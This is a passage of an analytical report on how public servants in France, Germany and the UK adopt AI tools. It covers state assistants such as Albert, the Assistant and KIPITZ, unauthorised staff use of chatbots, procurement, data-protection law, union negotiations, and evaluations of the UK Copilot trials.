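Nine ministries told the inspectors how far their own projects had got. Each reported between 0 and 74 tools at the proof-of-concept stage, an early test of whether an idea works, but only between 1 and 15 in service. In their summary, the inspectors call the proofs of concept "projects carried out", which makes the ministry with 74 sound much further along than it was.

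Some of the tools are highly specialised. The interior ministry has one that transcribes interviews with child victims, and the customs service is developing another to spot illicit goods in scans of parcels. But the armed forces, interior and ecological transition ministries have each built much the same general assistant for drafting and summarising, called GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG respectively. Each ministry decides on its own projects, and no steering body coordinates them.

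In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government defended starting with small trials among volunteers, which allow quick adjustments. That is a sensible way to begin, but ministries mostly pay for AI from innovation budgets that do not cover the cost of running a tool year after year. A trial can therefore succeed technically without leading to regular use. The inspectors cite estimates that 70% to 95% of AI proofs of concept never go into production, in companies and foreign administrations too.

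The French state spent little on AI. Between 2023 and 2025, DINUM committed €8.7 million and the ministries spent about €26.2 million, not counting the defence ministry's AI agency. The total is roughly €12 million a year. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale in spring 2026, an official put the state's digital spending at €4.2 billion a year, so AI accounted for about 0.3% of it.

France Travail, the public employment service, spent €18.7 million over the same three years for a workforce of about 55,000, or about €340 per employee. DINUM and the ministries spent between €17 and €35 per state employee, depending on whether teachers count as potential users. France Travail also has a specialist team of 60, and its senior management leads its strategy. It began testing its own assistant, ChatFT, in March 2024 because it recognised that staff would probably use ChatGPT if it offered them nothing.

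Cunéo and colleagues report that 51,000 France Travail staff had adopted ChatFT by the end of 2025. They also write that the agency's AI tools affect only about 37,600 staff, so the higher figure may include everyone who has ever opened the assistant. The inspectors cite 2024 OECD figures on public employment services in 39 countries. About half of these services had no AI, and only 32%, including France Travail, had several AI systems. At least one large French public employer was therefore ahead of most of its foreign counterparts.

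AI adoption is far more uneven in local government. About 90% of metropolitan authorities and 85% of regions had started an AI project by 2025, but 73% of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants had not tried AI and did not plan to in 2026. If Public First's French sample included many people from small town halls, low scores for tools and systems would be unsurprising.

The inspectors also point to older causes. French public bodies spend 1.6% of national output on running costs, compared with 1.9% for other European administrations. Years of underinvestment have left the French bodies with old computer systems that are hard to connect to AI, although the inspectors say all EU countries have this problem.

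### Albert, the assistant that never reached all staff

The state did try to provide a common assistant, Albert, which DINUM developed and described as sovereign, open and made by and for public servants. DINUM planned to offer it first to volunteer advisers at France Services, a network of local offices that help people with administrative procedures. In May 2024 the government announced that Albert would become the standard tool for all public sector staff.

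This did not happen. By the time the inspectors reported, DINUM was testing a different assistant, called the Assistant, with 10,000 staff. That trial began in December 2025, and Public First's survey ended on 5 December, so hardly any of the survey's French respondents can have had a general assistant from central government. Some will have had one from their own ministry or agency.

The inspectors found a real shortage of tools, which makes the French answers on this subject more credible. A habit of giving lukewarm answers may still have lowered the share who reported investment in AI tools.

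### How many staff use AI without permission

Many staff who had no approved assistant found their own. Cunéo and colleagues write that this shadow AI "could affect up to 40% of public officials", and they make ending it a priority. But the figure comes from a September 2025 study by SNDGCT, the association of senior local government managers, and describes only local authority staff. The inspectors extended it to the whole public sector, including ministries, hospitals and schools, and their main report does not give the sample size or the question asked.

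The share for all public servants could be higher or lower. Local staff often have no approved tool, so nearly all their use of AI would be unauthorised. A ministry with its own assistant may have more AI users but fewer unauthorised ones. Commentators have since dropped the distinction between local staff and public servants as a whole. For example, Theuret (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les services publics*, cites the inspectors for a figure of nearly 40% of public servants without mentioning that it came from local government.

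A government online survey produced an even higher figure. DITP, the directorate in charge of modernising the state, ran it in early 2026 among staff who had already encountered AI tools. *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026) reports that 55% used chatbots informally at work, on their own initiative. This can't be an estimate for all staff, since 89% of respondents already used AI at work.

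The survey is more useful as evidence that approved tools don't end informal use. In the same group, 85% used AI tools supplied by their employer. If this figure and the one for informal use refer to the same respondents, at least 40% used both kinds of tool. O'Sullivan found something similar in Scotland, where some staff preferred ChatGPT or Claude to the approved tool.

The finding that 40% use AI without permission is only just compatible with Public First's finding that about 45% of French public servants have never used AI at work. If both figures held for the whole public sector, only 15% would have used AI solely with permission, and nearly three-quarters of all French users would be acting without permission. That is conceivable for 2025, when so few staff had an approved assistant. But one study covered local authorities and the other an opt-in panel from all levels of government,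 so the 15% is not a reliable estimate.

The inspectors took shadow AI as a sign that staff were eager to use AI, whereas Public First found that French public servants were the least optimistic of those in the ten countries. A divided workforce would explain both findings. A large minority is keen enough to use AI without waiting for permission, and a group of about the same size has never tried it.

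### Which public jobs AI could change

AI can do little to change the work of many people in France's public workforce. To estimate how many, the inspectors used a four-step method from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

The ILO used AI to score about 30,000 tasks from the occupations in its international classification on a scale from 0 (automation is impossible) to 1 (AI could do the task with no human involvement). It then classified each occupation by its tasks' average score and how much the scores vary. The variation matters because an occupation with one task at 0.9 and another at 0.1 has the same average as one with both tasks at 0.5, yet AI would change the two jobs in very different ways.

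This produced four tiers of exposed occupations, from tier 1, where the average score is low but a few tasks could be automated, to tier 4, where nearly all tasks have high scores. Two less exposed groups fall below these tiers. Finally, Cunéo and colleagues matched the ILO's categories to official staff numbers for the French public service in 2022.

| Group | Public servants | Share | Typical jobs |
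|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed (tiers 1 to 4) | 1.13 million | 20% | Office and payroll staff, secretaries, accountants, software developers, tax inspectors |
| Low exposure | 1.29 million | 23% | Nurses, social workers, university lecturers, managers |
| Largely unexposed | 2.67 million | 47% | Schoolteachers, care assistants, police officers, cleaners, doctors |
| Armed forces, not scored | 0.18 million | 3% | – |
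| Missing from the classification | about 0.4 million | 7% | – |

Only 13% of public servants, just over 700,000 people, are in the two highest tiers. The rest of the exposed group have jobs in which AI could take over some tasks but not most.

The inspectors warn that these figures understate what AI could do. The ILO scores teachers mainly on their time with pupils, although AI might help them prepare lessons or mark work. It also largely leaves out help with medical diagnosis. Managers are in the low-exposure group, yet they made up about a third of questionnaire respondents in the trial of the state assistant, and most testers found it useful.

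The mix of jobs could explain part of France's low score. A police officer on patrol has less reason than a payroll clerk to try AI or to notice whether the organisation's systems include it.

But job mix can't explain the whole gap with other countries. Suppose that 85% of desk workers have used AI at work, and 35% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but they are generous to the argument because the difference between them is so large. A sample in which 40% had desk jobs would then give the French result:

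0.40 × 85% + 0.60 × 35% = 55%

The sample would reach the ten-country average of 74% only if 78% of it had desk jobs, almost twice the French share. Singapore, India and the UK also employ many teachers, nurses and police officers, so the share of desk jobs in their public services can't be nearly that much higher than in France's.

Some smaller differences between countries' public workforces are likely. Where private companies or charities run more of the schools and hospitals, office staff will make up a larger share of the public payroll. The inspectors did not repeat their calculation for other countries, so the size of this effect is unknown. The respondents on each panel could differ more than the workforces do, and Public First has not published the occupations of its French respondents. Public First could test the explanation by comparing office staff in France with office staff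 elsewhere.

### The trial of the state assistant

The Assistant is a chat tool that runs on models from the French company Mistral AI. DINUM gave out 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026. DITP evaluated the trial with researchers from several public laboratories, focusing on the justice ministry and the economic and financial ministries.

The results were mostly favourable. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) reports that 75% of testers in these ministries found the tool useful for their job and 65% would recommend it to a colleague. In the finance ministries, half of those who answered used it at least once a week and another 41% at least once a month. About 71% of uses involved producing something, such as a draft, a summary or a translation, while 28% were requests for information or advice. Two-thirds of testers thought it saved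 them time.

These testers were not typical French public servants. Of those who answered, 86% belonged to the highest civil service grade, and only 20% of testers were beginners with AI. Responses from the finance ministries also fell from 1,359 in December to 874 in March and 465 in June. Testers who had lost interest in the assistant had little reason to complete another questionnaire about it, so the later results probably overstate its popularity.

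Although 80% of all testers had tried the assistant for at least two purposes, 43% of beginners used it for only one. This is a bad sign for a wider launch, because beginners will make up a much larger share of users. It also suggests that training should include examples from people's own jobs. Testers named not knowing which features suited their work as an obstacle second most often, after doubts about the reliability of the answers.

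When asked about the risks in June, 76% of respondents in the finance ministries mentioned errors, 60% leaks of sensitive data, 46% a loss of knowledge or skills, and 25% job cuts. These respondents had chosen to keep answering questions about the tool, so colleagues who avoided it may well be more worried.

### The extension to a million staff

On 16 June 2026 the government opened the assistant to about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *l'État généralise le recours à un assistant IA pour les agents* (2026). DITP sent out its final questionnaire that month, so the results from it are very unlikely to have influenced the decision.

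The inspectors had recommended in April that all public servants should have a secure general assistant. The extension covers only some of France's more than five million public servants. DINUM's *L'Assistant* describes the tool as intended for staff of the state administration and the bodies it supervises. This excludes local authorities, even though the 40% estimate for shadow AI came from their staff, so town hall employees who use ChatGPT without permission have no new alternative.

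The tool is cheap. According to Cunéo and colleagues, computing capacity for 10,000 active users costs about €300,000 a year. They assume that only 10% of staff with access are active, so this capacity is enough to serve nearly 100,000 people. The inspectors estimate that serving a million staff at that rate would cost about €3 million a year.

That budget depends on most people not using the assistant. Half of the respondents in the finance ministries were active users each week. If half of the million people with access were too, the assistant would cost €15 million a year at the same price. That is only €15 per person with access, but more than DINUM and the ministries together spent on all AI in an average year between 2023 and 2025.

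The government does not appear to have published any usage figures since the launch, and the fact that a million people have access does not show how many use the tool. The launch came more than six months after Public First's survey, so the index does not reflect the tool's effects. A repeat survey could show some improvement in France's enablement score if enough respondents work for the state and know that the tool exists.

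### The case for a sovereign tool, and the case against

Data protection is the government's main reason for wanting staff to use French and European tools. In his foreword to DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, argues that data about French citizens should not pass through servers the state does not control. The guide explains that even a service hosted in the EU can fall under American law, notably the Cloud Act, if an American company operates or controls it.

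Dependence on a few suppliers is also a concern. Officials at the hearing in the Assemblée nationale described work to identify the state's digital dependencies, whose priorities include AI software, databases and graphics cards. A dominant supplier can raise its prices or change its product, and a government with no alternative has to accept either.

But complete independence is out of reach. Even a French model needs specialised chips, and Cunéo and colleagues call for less reliance on foreign ones. They found that most of the 13 countries they studied try to control their data and infrastructure but still buy commercial products. Hosting that meets SecNumCloud, the French state's security standard, often costs 20% to 40% more. That premium makes sense for medical or tax files, but less so for summarising a public report.

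In practice, French policy is less strict than the minister's foreword suggests. The guide allows ministries to use paid versions of ChatGPT or Claude with contractual safeguards. At the national old-age insurance fund, 9,000 staff already use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for tasks such as writing emails.

Critics say the state assistant is not good enough. In *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, an opinion article in the free-market journal Contrepoints, Carbon (2026) notes that 57% of testers in DITP's evaluation thought other generative AI tools met their needs better, a result the government's press material left out. One tester said ChatGPT gave fuller and better-structured answers. Carbon expects staff to keep using ChatGPT or Gemini unless the assistant improves quickly.

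His headline, that the assistant serves staff poorly, overstates the evidence. A tool can be useful without being the best, and 75% of the same testers found it useful, while 56% said they used non-sovereign tools less often at work because of it. If both questions went to the same people, at least 13% had moved some of their work to the assistant despite thinking other tools were better. For them, permission and data protection apparently mattered more than quality.

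Carbon's prediction is still plausible. The 56% had reduced their use of other tools but may not have stopped using them. In DITP's separate survey of staff who had encountered AI, 47% named the performance and quality of the tools provided as a main obstacle, a larger share than for any other obstacle. Commercial models improve quickly, so an assistant that testers found slightly worse in the spring could be far behind a year later if DINUM doesn't update it.

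Some testers also complained that they could not enter sensitive data. This weakens the case for the assistant more than a comparison of writing quality does, because a state-controlled tool loses much of its advantage over a commercial one if staff may not use it for confidential files.

### New rules and talks with the unions

The guide, dated June 2026, is the first to cover all ministries, according to Weka's *IA : un guide pour accompagner les agents de l'État* (2026). It begins by explicitly allowing public servants to use AI, provided they protect data, choose suitable tools and check the results. This comes close to the "safe harbour" rules that Public First recommended. It also meets a need, since even among the AI-exposed staff whom DITP surveyed, 31% did not know whether their organisation had a charter for using AI.

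DINUM's guide divides tools into three classes. Staff should choose tools from the state first. They may also use paid commercial tools that their administration supplies, after checking which data these may handle. They may use free commercial tools only where their ministry allows it, and only for information that could be made public. Staff can check this by asking whether the information could go on a website that anyone can read. They may therefore use a free chatbot to summarise a published law, but not the minutes of an internal meeting or a citizen's file.

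Under the guide, staff should also disclose when AI has played a substantial part in a document or decision, avoid it where a simpler tool would do, and not give it tasks they could not do themselves. If they follow this advice, some will use AI less, which could lower an adoption score while improving the quality of their work.

The guide has no regulatory force, and any ministry's own charter takes precedence over it. Stronger commitments depend on an agreement with the unions. Amiel opened negotiations on an agreement for the whole public service, and the justice ministry moved faster with its own. Lesueur (2026) reports in *Signature d'un accord-cadre sur l'utilisation de l'IA au Ministère de la Justice* that all but two of the ministry's unions had signed by late July. This agreement covers training, transparency and risk, and sets up a joint committee to review progress.

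By mid-September, the national talks had reached their final stage. Banque des Territoires' *Le projet d'accord-cadre entend garantir une IA au service de l'humain* (2026) describes a draft framework agreement that put people "at the centre" and provided for continued discussion of AI at national and local levels.

Jobs were the main point of dispute. Writing for the civil service branch of the union Force ouvrière (FO), Grolier (2026) objected in *Intelligence artificielle dans la Fonction publique* that nothing in the draft stopped the government from using productivity gains to justify job cuts. In *L'IA en discussions à Bercy*, Kerhoas (2026) recalled that finance ministry managers had used earlier software projects to cut posts in anticipation of savings. Amiel promises that AI will not replace public servants. But the unions' suspicion is understandable, because the Prime Minister's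 Office had asked the inspectors about productivity gains, and Carbon, who takes the opposite side from the unions, wants the state to reduce its staff.

Grolier also objects that the draft would allow the administration to hold staff responsible for misusing systems whose workings and training data they do not control. The guide similarly makes whoever sends or publishes a text responsible for it, even if AI wrote it. This protects citizens, who need a person to hold to account, but it also gives cautious employees a good reason not to use AI, particularly if they have not been trained. Only 31% of the AI-exposed staff in DITP's survey had received any training from their employer.

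The agreement was still pending on 30 November. According to Lesueur (2026), in *Quel que soit le sujet, le gouvernement peine à finaliser des accords*, four unions or federations supported it (CFDT, Unsa, CFE-CGC and FA-FP), but FO would sign only if the government met its final demands, and the government had not responded. Lesueur doubted that the agreement would ever take effect. Elections that determine each union's weight in the public service were due to begin on 3 December.

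## AI tools, audits and training in Germany and the UK

Germany already had a state-run AI platform for its federal staff when Public First ran its survey, while France was about to start testing a common assistant. The British government has mostly built tools for particular tasks, and many public bodies buy a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot. In both countries, auditors and members of parliament have learned more about what the government has built than about how many people use it.

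### KIPITZ, the German federal platform

KIPITZ is the AI portal of ITZBund, the German federal government's IT service provider. In an answer to parliament on 21 November 2025, the government called it the central platform for generative AI in the federal administration (Bundesregierung, 2025). Staff use it for everyday tasks such as summarising, translating and searching documents.

The platform dates from 2024. A ministry paper from April of that year, released by the freedom of information site FragDenStaat (2024), set out a four-stage plan to start on Microsoft's Azure cloud and later move to ITZBund's own hardware. The move was complete by July 2026. In a second answer to parliament, the Bundesregierung (2026) wrote that KIPITZ runs in ITZBund's data centres and sends no data to outside AI providers. Staff may enter documents at the lowest level of official secrecy, which is an advantage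 over the French assistant, whose testers complained that they could not enter sensitive data.

It is unclear how much the government is spending on KIPITZ. According to heise online's *Invisible Revolution*, the 2026 budget set aside €1.7 million for the platform, while the estimated hardware costs were €40 million. At that rate, the hardware would take more than 23 years to pay for, so most of the money must come from another budget or still be missing.

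Neither of the government's answers gives a number of users, but the second shows where staff have access, because it lists the AI rules of individual ministries and agencies. The economy, finance, interior, agriculture and housing ministries refer to KIPITZ in their entries. The environment ministry has its own assistant, KIRAS, and the radiation protection office runs several language models on its own computers. The Foreign Office trains its staff on the applications F13 and PLAIN. Germany therefore has some of the duplication that inspectors found in France, but several ministries share a common platform.

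KIPITZ could have had only a limited effect on Germany's index score, because it serves the federal administration and almost three-quarters of Public First's German respondents worked outside it.

### Different rules in each ministry

Germany's federal interior ministry published general AI guidelines in March 2025, eight months before the survey. Ministries and agencies can add their own rules, and the government's list from July 2026 shows how much these differ.

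| Body | What staff may use | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Economy ministry | KIPITZ | Two-hour online course with five tests, required before access |
| Finance ministry | KIPITZ; public AI services only for public data and without logging in | Courses from 15 minutes to several weeks |
| Environment ministry | KIRAS; no AI on external servers | Introductory session and regular refreshers |
| Development ministry | In-house and external generative AI, under its guidelines | 90-minute course, required before use |
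| Customs administration | Only the AI systems prescribed for its work | Its own learning module |
| Central tax office | Public AI services, without registering, for web research and translating public information | Online film and test |
| Robert Koch Institute (public health) | External services such as ChatGPT, under rules on confidentiality and labelling | Courses from basic to advanced |

Germany's environment ministry bans external AI services, while the Robert Koch Institute has a guideline on how to use them. With so many different rules, it is not surprising that many of Public First's German respondents were unsure of their workplace's policy.

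The list also shows that many AI courses are available to federal staff. A federal academy offers a set of them to the whole administration, and the Thünen Institute, which does agricultural research, lists eight courses for 2026, some lasting 14 weeks. Few bodies report how many people have taken a course, but the office for nuclear waste safety reports that all its staff have completed basic training with a final test. More than half of the Germans in Public First's survey had received no AI training, and most of them worked for states or municipalities, which this list does not cover.

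Compulsory courses make sure users know the risks, but they may put people off. Someone who wants help with one email may not find two hours of training worthwhile when ChatGPT is available immediately.

The government's attitude has become more encouraging. In its July answer, it called AI a regular working tool and argued that a modern administration must use it. The opposition party Die Linke asked its questions after the newspaper *Die Zeit* reported that AI had written at least one speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. The government did not say which speeches AI had helped to write, but replied that texts checked by a person do not normally need a label. The answer gives the sort of clear direction that most of Public First's German respondents lacked, though it came after the survey.

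### The register and the federal auditors

In 2024 the German government told parliament about more than 200 AI applications in the federal administration. By November 2025 it no longer offered a complete list, because firewalls, word processors and other ordinary software now contain AI. Instead, it referred members of parliament to its public register, the "marketplace of AI possibilities" (MaKI). It also withheld information about the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services.

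The European register described earlier appears to miss many German projects. In March 2026 it listed 220 German cases from all levels of government, little more than the federal administration alone had reported in 2024.

MaKI is supposed to let authorities find and reuse each other's AI systems. Its rules for entries, the *Regelung Eintragung* (2025), cover AI systems that German authorities develop or use. For example, ITZBund enters KIPITZ in MaKI as the system's provider.

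The government named two safeguards against ministries building the same thing twice: MaKI and the digital ministry's power to approve or reject major federal IT spending. The Federal Court of Audit, or Bundesrechnungshof, examined the approval power in *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2026), a report to parliament's budget committee on 31 July 2026. It found that the digital ministry had checked only some of the projects within the deadlines for drawing up the budget, and that nobody had settled what happens if another ministry ignores its conditions. The digital ministry replied that it had never planned to check every project by then and could still impose conditions later. The auditors doubted that conditions imposed after the budget was complete would be lawful or effective.

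They also criticised the government's targets. In October 2025 it promised to be using AI applications to automate administrative services within six months. It did not specify which services, how many, or when the six months began, so a single application would meet the target. The digital ministry was also due to provide a tool for tracking such promises within four months, but did not expect it to be fully operational until autumn 2026, a year after the government adopted its plan.

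These findings concern how the government manages digital projects in general, and the auditors did not assess how well KIPITZ works. Still, the findings make it less likely that the government knows whether its AI programmes are on schedule. A year earlier, the Bundesrechnungshof's *Ein langer Weg zur zentralen IT des Bundes* (2025) found that the government still lacked some of what it needed for an efficient central IT system.

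### Why Germany has no common offer

Under the German constitution, the 16 states carry out most federal laws, and municipalities run many of the offices that people visit. The federal government can give its own staff an AI assistant but cannot simply impose one on municipalities. Joint projects go through the IT Planning Council, where the federal government and the states agree on shared systems.

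In November 2024 the Council decided to open the MaKI register to the states as a pilot. A year later, five states and a few municipalities had tested it and were about to register and enter their first systems. A common assistant with shared costs and data protection rules will probably take longer to set up than a register.

The government's main answer is the Deutschland-Stack, a set of shared digital components for all levels of government, planned for early 2028. The auditors found that important technical standards were still missing. The Council had already chosen some of the software before anyone could check whether it would meet those standards, so authorities may have to pay to adapt it later.

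This plan includes an AI cloud. In May 2026 the digital ministry awarded Deutsche Telekom and SAP a contract for what T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026) presents as the first shared AI infrastructure for the federal government, states and municipalities. A second group of companies also won a place. STACKIT's *A milestone for digital sovereignty*, from a member of that group, puts the project's value at about €250 million. Both groups name KIPITZ as an early use. Euro Security's *Telekom is building a sovereign AI platform for the German government* (2026) describes KIPITZ as part of a platform on Telekom's infrastructure, but two months later the government still said KIPITZ was in ITZBund's data centres, so the move had presumably not happened.

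Google, the sponsor of Public First's index, and the German IT company adesso both formally complained about the award but later withdrew their complaints. Google's interest in government cloud contracts therefore extends to Germany.

Local government has also been building its own platforms. VITAKO's *Branchenticker Nr. 14* (2026), a newsletter from the association of municipal IT providers, describes KoKI, a platform from three providers in western Germany. Two months later VITAKO (2026) presented another, DAVINKI, in its magazine. These may suit small towns better than a federal system would, and the towns don't have to wait until 2028 for them. But each provider has to solve much the same security and data protection problems.

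There is also a dispute about who should provide the common platform. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Cloud und GovTech* that municipal IT providers accuse the association GovTech Deutschland of building a rival set of platforms outside the official bodies. GovTech has its own cloud contract, also worth up to €250 million. The digital ministry is a member of the association, and one of the ministry's state secretaries chairs the association's presiding board. A municipality that wants an AI assistant may therefore have to choose between its usual IT provider, GovTech and the future federal cloud, or wait to see which lasts.

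### Whether the law discourages use

In its German factsheet, Public First names three laws that it believes discourage public servants from using AI: the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. These laws require much more of a system that decides who receives benefits than of an AI office assistant.

| Law | Assistant for drafting and summarising | System that decides on benefits |
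|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Staff need enough training to use it properly. Published AI text on matters of public interest needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Counts as high-risk. It needs risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. The authority must assess the effects on people's rights, register its use and inform applicants |
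| GDPR | Personal data need a legal basis and adequate security, and staff should enter no more than necessary. An outside provider needs a data processing contract | The same, plus an impact assessment in most cases. A fully automated decision needs a law that allows it and protects the applicant |
| Federal Data Protection Act | Lets federal bodies process personal data that they need for their tasks | Adds little, since separate social security law governs benefits data and allows full automation only if no case worker needs to examine the case |

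A benefits system can fall under the stricter rules even if it is described as only an aid to decisions. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a computer's recommendation. Software that only sorts incoming attachments is usually exempt from the high-risk rules.

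The legal duties are modest when officials use AI as an office assistant. An official who asks KIPITZ to shorten a published report enters hardly any personal data and makes no decision about anyone. Summarising a benefits claimant's medical file requires much more care, but officials already had to protect such files before they had AI tools.

The timing also makes the AI Act an unlikely cause of the German survey results. The rules on high-risk systems and labelling were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. When Public First questioned German staff in late 2025, the Act banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and required employers to make sure staff understood the AI they used. This requirement should encourage training, and several of the federal agencies cite it as the reason for their courses.

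The Federal Data Protection Act mainly covers federal bodies, so it is irrelevant to most of the sample. States have their own data protection laws, which also apply to their municipalities.

These laws don't explain very well how the countries rank on empowerment, the dimension that covers clear permission to use AI. If the laws were a major obstacle, German public servants should also feel clearly less free to use AI than those in countries without them. But Germany scored 42, while Japan, where none of the three laws governs public offices, scored 39. The UK, which has kept much of the GDPR but is outside the AI Act, scored 49. Other differences between the countries could still hide some effect of the laws.

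The federal bodies' different rules are stronger evidence that managers have a good deal of freedom in how they apply the law. The environment ministry and the Robert Koch Institute are both subject to the AI Act and the GDPR, but one forbids what the other allows.

The law may still discourage people indirectly, because it is hard to work out what it requires. In November 2025 each federal authority was classifying its own AI systems under the AI Act, and the government had not finished drafting the law that would set up German enforcement. It was still building BeKI, its advisory centre on AI, with a planned budget of €2.4 million for 2026. A small municipality without a specialist lawyer could reasonably decide to wait. German respondents asked for clear guidance and assurance about data privacy, which fits this explanation. A government could provide both without changing any of the three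 laws.

### British tools and training

In January 2025 the British government introduced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants from its specialist team, the Incubator for AI (i.AI). The set is named after the senior official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Consult sorts responses to public consultations by theme, Minute writes up meetings, and other tools search parliamentary debates and laws. Redbox, also part of the original set, was a general assistant for summarising and drafting. i.AI later added Extract, which turns old planning documents and maps into digital data.

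Tools like Consult help a small number of people with a long and tedious task. They may save more time per user than a chat tool, but most public servants never run a consultation or digitise a planning map. For general office work, several departments have tried Microsoft Copilot. Public First's UK respondents described uneven access, possibly because the tools staff have depend on what their department has bought.

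The government has also signed agreements with AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In July 2025 Google offered to train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030. That is less than a fifth of the UK's civil servants and under 2% of its public employees, who number roughly 550,000 and six million respectively. In Public First's survey, 54% of British respondents had received no AI training, a share that would hardly change even if Google trained all 100,000.

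The index recommends that public servants take courses from trusted technology providers, and its sponsor had offered such courses a few months before the survey. The courses may be good, and they cost the government little. But staff who learn on one company's products will probably find it easier to keep using them, which gives that company an advantage when departments buy AI.

In January 2026, after the survey, the UK government expanded its national AI skills programme, aiming to train 10 million workers by 2030. The courses are open to workers in every sector, so the total will not show how many public servants have taken one. Short general courses could help the 63% of British respondents who said they knew little or nothing about AI, but they can't cover which documents a council employee may upload, because that depends on her employer's rules.

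### What the British auditors and Parliament found

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, surveyed government bodies for a March 2024 report. AI use was low, but 70% of the bodies were testing or planning AI tools. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then took further evidence, and its report *Use of AI in Government* (2025) describes old computer systems and poor data as a risk to AI adoption across the public sector.

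In March 2025, 21 of the 72 old systems that the government had listed as its highest-risk still had no money for repairs. The other 51 had funding but had not necessarily been repaired. Old systems often hold the data that an AI tool would need, in forms that other software can't easily read. Without these data, an AI tool can still draft emails but can't check a claim against earlier records.

The Committee also found too little transparency. By January 2025, public bodies had published only 33 records about the algorithms they use to help make decisions. These records are meant for tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, so a chat assistant used for drafting would not normally need one. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of how much AI civil servants use. The low number is still a bad sign for public trust, because people can't question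 the use of a tool they don't know about.

The third problem was a shortage of skills. In the NAO's survey, 70% of bodies said that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier. About half of the jobs in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024. The Committee doubted that the government's planned reforms would succeed where earlier ones had failed.

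The Committee found few examples of large-scale AI use and no system for sharing what departments learned from their trials. It also reported concerns from suppliers, charities and academics that a few large technology companies dominate the market and could lock the government into their products. Agreements with companies such as Google make these concerns more pressing.

In January 2025 the government had already moved i.AI and two other digital teams into a new Government Digital Service, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It now has a programme of AI Exemplars, in which public bodies test AI on real services and learn how to expand what works. The UK Government's *Harness the power of AI for the public good* presents this programme alongside Consult, Extract and new guidance for public bodies. These measures address the Committee's complaints about isolated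 trials and weak leadership. But the document gives no figures for repaired systems, published records or users, so it can't show whether the problems of early 2025 have eased.

### Obstacles in both countries

Both governments have given a central ministry the job of coordinating AI without enough power to do it. The Committee was "seriously concerned" about whether the British department had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector. Germany's digital ministry can attach conditions to other ministries' IT projects but has no clear way to enforce them. Federalism makes coordination harder in Germany, but the much more centralised UK also struggles to turn separate trials into common services.

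Poor data is another shared obstacle. In *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, Menhard (2026) argues that German offices keep their knowledge in documents instead of machine-readable data. She criticises the digital ministry for promoting AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, without first solving this problem. Modern language models can read ordinary documents, so the problem matters less for summarising a file than for processing thousands of applications automatically.

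These findings support some of what staff told Public First. Embedding, the use of AI in daily systems, scored lowest in both countries. Old systems, poor data and trials that never expand are good reasons for low scores, so the scores are unlikely to reflect only a habit of giving lukewarm answers. Federal bodies also have different rules, which makes German staff's uncertainty about AI policies more believable.

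The Committee was worried about a shortage of specialists who can build and buy AI systems, while most of the British staff in the survey lacked even basic training. Hiring more data engineers would help with the shortage, but case workers would still need training in what an AI assistant can do and when to check its answers.

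## Whether AI tools improve public services: trials and evaluations

A country loses something by adopting AI slowly only if the tools make its public services better or cheaper. Governments have mostly tested this by asking staff how much time an AI assistant saves them. A few researchers have timed the work or compared users with non-users, but hardly anyone has measured the effects on the people who depend on the services.

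### The British Copilot trials

In the largest trial, 12 UK government organisations gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 employees for the last three months of 2024. Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, and can draw on any file its user has permission to open. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The UK government publicised this result alongside its aim of saving £45 billion by modernising the state.

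The 26 minutes is an average of users' own estimates. Towards the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users to choose from bands ranging from less than 5 minutes a day to more than an hour. It used the midpoint of each band except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving. The trial had no comparison group of staff without Copilot.

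About 36% of licence holders (7,115 people) answered the survey, and they were probably keener users than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If the people who did not answer saved no time, the average saving falls from 26 minutes to 9.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, ran its own evaluation of 1,000 licences. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked users to keep a diary for one week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses.

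The department then made two corrections, counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

| Task | Hours saved per use, as reported | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
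| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the average time saved on each task by the number of uses gives about 55 minutes per diary keeper per working day before the corrections and 25 minutes after them. The corrections may be too harsh, since a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up can still be useful, but without them a simple question about time saved can miss a lot. The corrected figure is close to the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes, although both depend on people guessing how long they would have taken without Copilot.

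To check the diaries, the department watched six Copilot users and five non-users at work. An analyst scored each piece of work for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had produced it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
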